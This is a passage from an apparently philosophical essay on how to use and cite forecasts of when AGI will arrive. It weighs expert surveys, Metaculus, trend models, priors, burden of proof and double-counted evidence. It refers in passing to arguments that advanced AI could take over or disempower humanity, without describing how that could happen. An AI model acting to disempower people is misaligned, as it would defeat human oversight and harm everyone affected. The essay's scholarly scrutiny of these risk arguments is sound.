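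The other premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction risk explains investment in AI, gives executives their influence over policy, or distracts from current harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed this risk. Companies still have to deal with current harms because these damage their brands. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

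They also reject the assumption that attention to one problem must reduce attention to another. Concern about extreme risks can strengthen the case for regulating AI now, and interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing bias from training data, which might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

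The steady interest in AI's present harms is good evidence that governments and companies have not stopped paying attention to them. It is weaker evidence against the claim that these harms would have received more attention if nobody had talked about extinction, because it does not show how much they would have received in that case. Some distraction is plausible because legislators have limited time.

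But even a large distraction would not make the arrival premise less likely to be true. News of an approaching hurricane may distract a city council from potholes, but that is not evidence that the forecast is wrong. In a 2024 blog post, Thorstad complained that companies use talk of existential risk to look safety-conscious and deflect attention from the harm they cause. Separately, he has questioned whether the singularity hypothesis is true.

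The expectation of near-term advanced AI leads longtermists to worry about it, rather than resulting from their ideology. Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, since people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than people who do not. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 1 percent chance of arriving this century may reasonably think that it already gets too much attention, while someone who gives it a 50 percent chance may think that it gets far too little.

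## Can philosophers responsibly rely on other people's forecasts?

Whether people can build dangerous AI by some date is an empirical question. Philosophical training does little to help answer it, so a philosopher who wants a date has to rely on someone else's forecast. Bales (2024) writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that many questions about AI's effects cannot be settled "from the philosopher's armchair".

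Bales relies very little on other people's forecasts. He assumes that AI systems will gain great power and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. To show that the assumption is worth exploring, he needs only the claim that general-purpose AI within decades is a live possibility, which he supports with a 2023 overview of expert opinion. If that overview were wrong by twenty years, almost nothing in his paper would change. Dung relies on forecasts more, because his first premise has a deadline. Carlsmith relies on them more still, because he multiplies a probability for 2070 by five others, so an error in it changes his final probability by the same proportion.

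### Choosing whom to trust

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, how qualified people rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Most predicted dates for advanced AI come from surveys of AI researchers, from forecasters such as superforecasters and Metaculus users, or from modelers such as Cotra, who calculate dates from trends.

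Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example is a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Most people in 2001 could only guess whether the prediction was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check it. Laypeople can check predictions of AI test scores in the same way, and on recent scores the AI experts did better than the superforecasters. But nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and its arrival may never be as easy to check as an eclipse, because people could argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

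Credentials are a poor guide to which forecasts philosophers should rely on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson who knows who paid for a report can allow for this, and can do the same with predictions by the heads of AI companies. Goldman considers bias more serious when a whole field shares it, because the experts will then agree with one another and outsiders will have trouble noticing it. AI researchers may all be inclined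 to think their field will succeed, and many people who model AI timelines took up the subject because they were already worried about it.

Modelers do best on arguments because they publish assumptions that others can test, while survey respondents usually give numbers without reasons. Goldman warns that laypeople often can't judge an expert's technical premises and may have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether one side answers objections more consistently than the other. Philosophers can sometimes judge the arguments directly. They don't need training in machine learning to see that machines able to do every task should also be able to do every job, or that a forecaster's date moved because she changed the definition of what she was forecasting.

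None of the three groups does best on every kind of evidence, so a philosopher has no good reason to use one group's date and ignore the other two groups' dates.

### A subject without a field of experts

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky goes further and argues that no field of experts on this question exists. Forecasting transformative AI involves machine learning, neuroscience, economic history and probability theory, and no job or degree covers them all. He compares it to predicting who will win an election, which is different from academic political science. He thinks relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology and forecasting it take different skills.

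He himself put the probability at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He has some sympathy for a skeptic who finds the discussion too small and insular and wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized one another's work and reached a consensus. But he gives three reasons for acting sooner.

One reason not to wait is that waiting could take too long. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science before reducing emissions. This reason depends on when AGI will arrive, which is the question in dispute, since there is time to wait if AGI is two centuries away. But the argument is not circular, because it requires only a significant chance that AGI is near, which Karnofsky has argued for separately.

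He also thinks taking the claim seriously is the best way to find out what is wrong with it, because experts rarely bother to refute an idea nobody believes. That is a good reason to publish the argument and fund research on it, but a weaker reason to believe it.

Finally, Karnofsky points out that people who always insist on a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem. This is true, but never requiring one would lead people to act on many false alarms. He partly answers this worry by addressing only those who have investigated as far as they practically can and whose one remaining doubt is the lack of consensus. Most philosophers who cite an arrival date in a footnote have not investigated that far.

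Karnofsky discloses that his organization, Open Philanthropy, produced many of the reports he relied on. It also paid outside specialists to review them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, an attempt by others to find faults in his post, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports and that his probabilities were reasonable given the reports' findings. More people work on the question now than in 2021, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the field as still young, with few independent models and no systematic attempts to reproduce the influential results.

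### Do the probabilities have any basis?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society only slowly, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. They say none of the three works for human extinction caused by AI.

- *Induction* from similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither tells us much about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
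- *Deduction* from a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.
- *Subjective judgment*, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But records reveal almost nothing about skill with very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of the better forecaster coming out ahead.

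They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, especially burdensome policy such as restricting the open release of AI models, because a government owes people a justification for limiting what they can do. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of extinction, and their objection is weaker against forecasts of arrival dates. Most estimates of the probability of AGI by 2100 are well above zero, so the problem of evaluating forecasts of very unlikely events mostly disappears. Suppose one forecaster gives 50 percent to events that happen 30 percent of the time, and a rival gives the correct 30 percent. After about 60 resolved questions, the rival has a 95 percent chance of scoring better. There is also more evidence for induction, since computing power and time horizons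 have grown for years and people can check whether the trends continue. But the step from those trends to AGI has no precedent, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts of AGI based on the brain's computation. They call the assumptions behind these forecasts far more tenuous than those behind asteroid estimates.

How much forecasters agree also depends on the date they are asked about. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor take differences this large, at least a hundredfold, as a sign that forecasters are guessing. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2026 panel agreed about AGI by 2100. But surveyed researchers disagreed about human-level AI by 2048 almost as widely as forecasters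 do about extinction.

Dung's premise 1 also requires AI that would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. No trend supports this part of the premise, and nobody has observed anything similar. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to it almost as strongly as to extinction. A philosopher can take a probability for AGI from other people's forecasts but has to argue independently that AGI would succeed in such an attempt.

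Defenders of forecasting can reply that refusing to give a number does not avoid judging the danger, since a government that spends nothing on it is treating it as small, distant or hopeless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests a compromise in which officials prepare for several AI futures without first agreeing on their probabilities, as defense planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. This works well for cheap precautions that would be useful in many of those futures, but less well for expensive ones, because planners can't prepare for everything, and choosing which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for already involves a rough judgment of probability.

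### What can ignorance support?

Dung admits that predicting technology is very hard and often impossible. He says this difficulty "cuts both ways": it should stop people from being certain that AGI will arrive in a given period, but also from being extremely confident that it won't arrive by 2100. He is right about both extremes, but his advice is consistent with probabilities as far apart as 5 percent and 90 percent.

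Someone who knows nothing about the date of arrival should not default to a probability of 50 percent. If ignorance justified 50 percent for arrival by 2100, it would also justify 50 percent for arrival by 2050. The probability of arrival between 2050 and 2100 would then be zero, which ignorance cannot justify.

A more careful method uses the little that everyone does know. People have tried to build human-level AI since about 1956 and have not succeeded. Suppose that a forecaster gave the first year of work a 1 in k chance of success and lowered this figure after each failure by a standard rule, a generalization of the mathematician Laplace's "rule of succession". After n years of failure, the probability of success within the next m years is:

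m ÷ (n + m + k − 1)

From 2026 to 2100, n is 70 and m is 74. The formula gives 51 percent by 2100 if the first year had a 1 in 2 chance, and 17 percent if it had a 1 in 300 chance. A more elaborate calculation that Karnofsky cites also counts the growing number of researchers and the computing power they use. Its central estimates are 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

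These figures leave out nearly all the evidence about how AI works and how fast it is improving, so they are better as starting points than as conclusions. They support Dung's modest claim that arrival by 2100 deserves a significant probability, but a probability above one-half has to be justified by evidence about AI.

Because the result depends heavily on the choice of k, one could keep the whole range of 17 to 51 percent, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, instead of choosing a number within it. If the remaining premises of Dung's argument have a joint probability of 25 percent, the range for disempowerment by this route is about 4 to 13 percent. Someone who favors strict regulation at any risk above 1 percent would then favor it here, but someone whose threshold is 10 percent would have to find more evidence or decide how cautious to be, because 10 percent falls within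 the range.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but the range can't be as wide as one likes. A person who starts with every probability between 0 and 100 percent will learn almost nothing from ordinary evidence, because however much evidence there is, some starting probabilities are low enough to stay near zero.

The remaining option is to give no probability at all. Bales agrees with the philosophers Matteo Colombo and Gualtiero Piccinini that people don't understand general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it. That rules out a confident estimate, but a philosopher could still give a wide range of probabilities. Someone with no view about the probability could not object that Carlsmith's 65 percent is too high.

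### Who has the burden of proof?

When evidence is this weak, each side tends to say the other must prove its case. Dung thinks critics of scaling have the burden of saying which capacities language models lack and why more scale is unlikely to provide them. Cappelen and colleagues say their framework puts the burden on people who doubt the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories of destruction. Thorstad puts the burden on defenders of the singularity hypothesis because they predict something so unusual.

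Dung has to assume that a trend will continue unless someone can say what will stop it, and that this particular trend leads to AGI. The first assumption is reasonable for the next few years of a trend but gets weaker the further ahead the trend is projected. An investor can doubt that a company whose sales have doubled every year for five years will keep doubling them for another twenty, even if she has no idea what will go wrong.

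A skeptic can expect humanity to survive without knowing how, because only one layer of protection has to work. If each of the four layers that Cappelen and colleagues describe has an even chance of working, humanity has about a 94 percent chance of surviving, although nobody could say beforehand which layer would save it. Cappelen and colleagues, however, have to assume that a skeptic must say which one. Their argument is stronger against people who consider the risk negligible, since these people must be very confident in the layers taken together and should be able to explain why.

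Thorstad has to assume that explosive growth in intelligence is improbable before we look at the evidence for it. That assumption is plausible for a thousandfold increase over a short period, but it does not extend to human-level AI by 2100, which most surveyed experts consider likely. Thorstad's burden of proof is therefore compatible with Dung's. Someone could demand strong evidence for an intelligence explosion and also expect anyone who is sure that scaling will fail to give a reason.

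These disagreements are fundamentally about starting probabilities. Suppose that progress since 2022 is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2100 as if it won't. A person who started at 20 percent should now be at 50 percent, while a person who started at 2 percent should be at about 8 percent. Each may feel that the other has failed to meet a burden of proof, although both have responded correctly to the same evidence. They would do better to argue about their starting probabilities. The burden of proof also depends on what someone asserts. "AGI will arrive by 2040" and "AGI will not arrive this century" are both strong claims that need strong evidence, whereas the claim that AGI might arrive this century needs much less.

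### Counting the same evidence twice

A philosopher may cite several sources to support a predicted date, as Carlsmith does and as Bales and colleagues do. How much the additional sources add depends on how independent they are of one another.

Goldman explains this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's own testimony, because they would agree with him whether or not he was right. The same is true of a less devoted follower who repeats 80 percent of his claims but is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones. Her agreement counts as evidence only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong.

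Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Three sources predict it, and each would be twice as likely to make that prediction if it were true as if it were false. If the sources are independent, the reader should raise the estimate to about 89 percent. If two of them only repeat the third, the estimate should rise only to about 67 percent.

Forecasts of AI fall somewhere between these cases. Metaculus users can read the surveys and the computing models before they answer, and researchers who answer surveys see other people's predicted dates in the news. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the published medians from the Persuasion Tournament could anchor later forecasters, especially in contests that reward people for predicting one another's answers. Karnofsky admits that he and his colleagues often began from their impressions of the views of other people who had thought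 a lot about the subject. Even forecasters who never read one another have watched the same language models improve, and may all have misjudged what the improvement means.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar. It also notes that the companies making the boldest predictions are often the ones investing the most, so their spending does not independently confirm their predictions. Yet it describes surveys, prediction markets and computing models as independent methods whose agreement strengthens the case that AGI is coming sooner than people used to think. Given what the paper says about how forecasters influence one another, that agreement deserves less weight.

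A second source is most useful when it could have revealed a mistake in the first. John Crox, for example, reviewed Davidson's model by comparing its assumptions with what had happened. One careful check like this can be more useful than several new forecasts by people who have read the old ones.

### Figures that go out of date

Academic publishing is slow compared with how quickly these forecasts change. A philosopher who cites the survey with the 2047 forecast in a paper published in 2027 will be giving readers opinions from 2023, even though the survey was published in 2025.

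Opinion can change a lot in that time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The technology changes even faster. Four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review first published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year.

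Philosophers can allow for revised forecasts by giving the date of the forecast as well as the date of publication, and by choosing a premise that would still hold if the forecast changed. A move from 2060 to 2047 hardly affects an argument with a deadline of 2100. It matters much more to an author who writes "soon", because that word may no longer be accurate if the next survey moves the date later again.

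### Rewriting a citation

The sentence "Experts expect AGI by 2047" could appear in the introduction to many papers, but it leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

| Missing detail | What the survey supports |
|---|---|
| Which experts | Researchers who had recently published at one of six AI venues; 15 percent of those contacted responded |
| Which event | Unaided machines *can* do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
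| How likely | 50 percent, averaged over people who disagree widely |
| On what condition | No major disruption to science |
| When they answered | October 2023 |

The author should also say how much the figure depends on the choice of source. The easiest way is to compare probabilities for roughly the same year. Other respondents to the same survey, whom the organizers asked about automating every occupation, gave only about a 20 percent chance by 2051. The 2026 expert panel's answers imply about 40 percent by 2050 for AI that matches professionals at non-physical work. The Metaculus date of 2032 or 2033 implies more than 50 percent by 2047, under a definition that is easier to meet than many others. A fuller version of the sentence might read:

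In October 2023, AI researchers gave on average a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if nothing seriously disrupted science. For other definitions of human-level AI, estimates for around 2050 range from about 20 percent to well over 50 percent.

The citation then supports the claim that human-level AI by mid-century is a serious possibility, but not the claim that experts expect it, since they are evenly divided under one definition and doubtful under another.

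An author defending Dung's premise should use the survey's figures for 2100 instead of 2047, because Dung's deadline is 2100. The author should also add that nobody asked the researchers whether such machines would defeat humanity if they tried.
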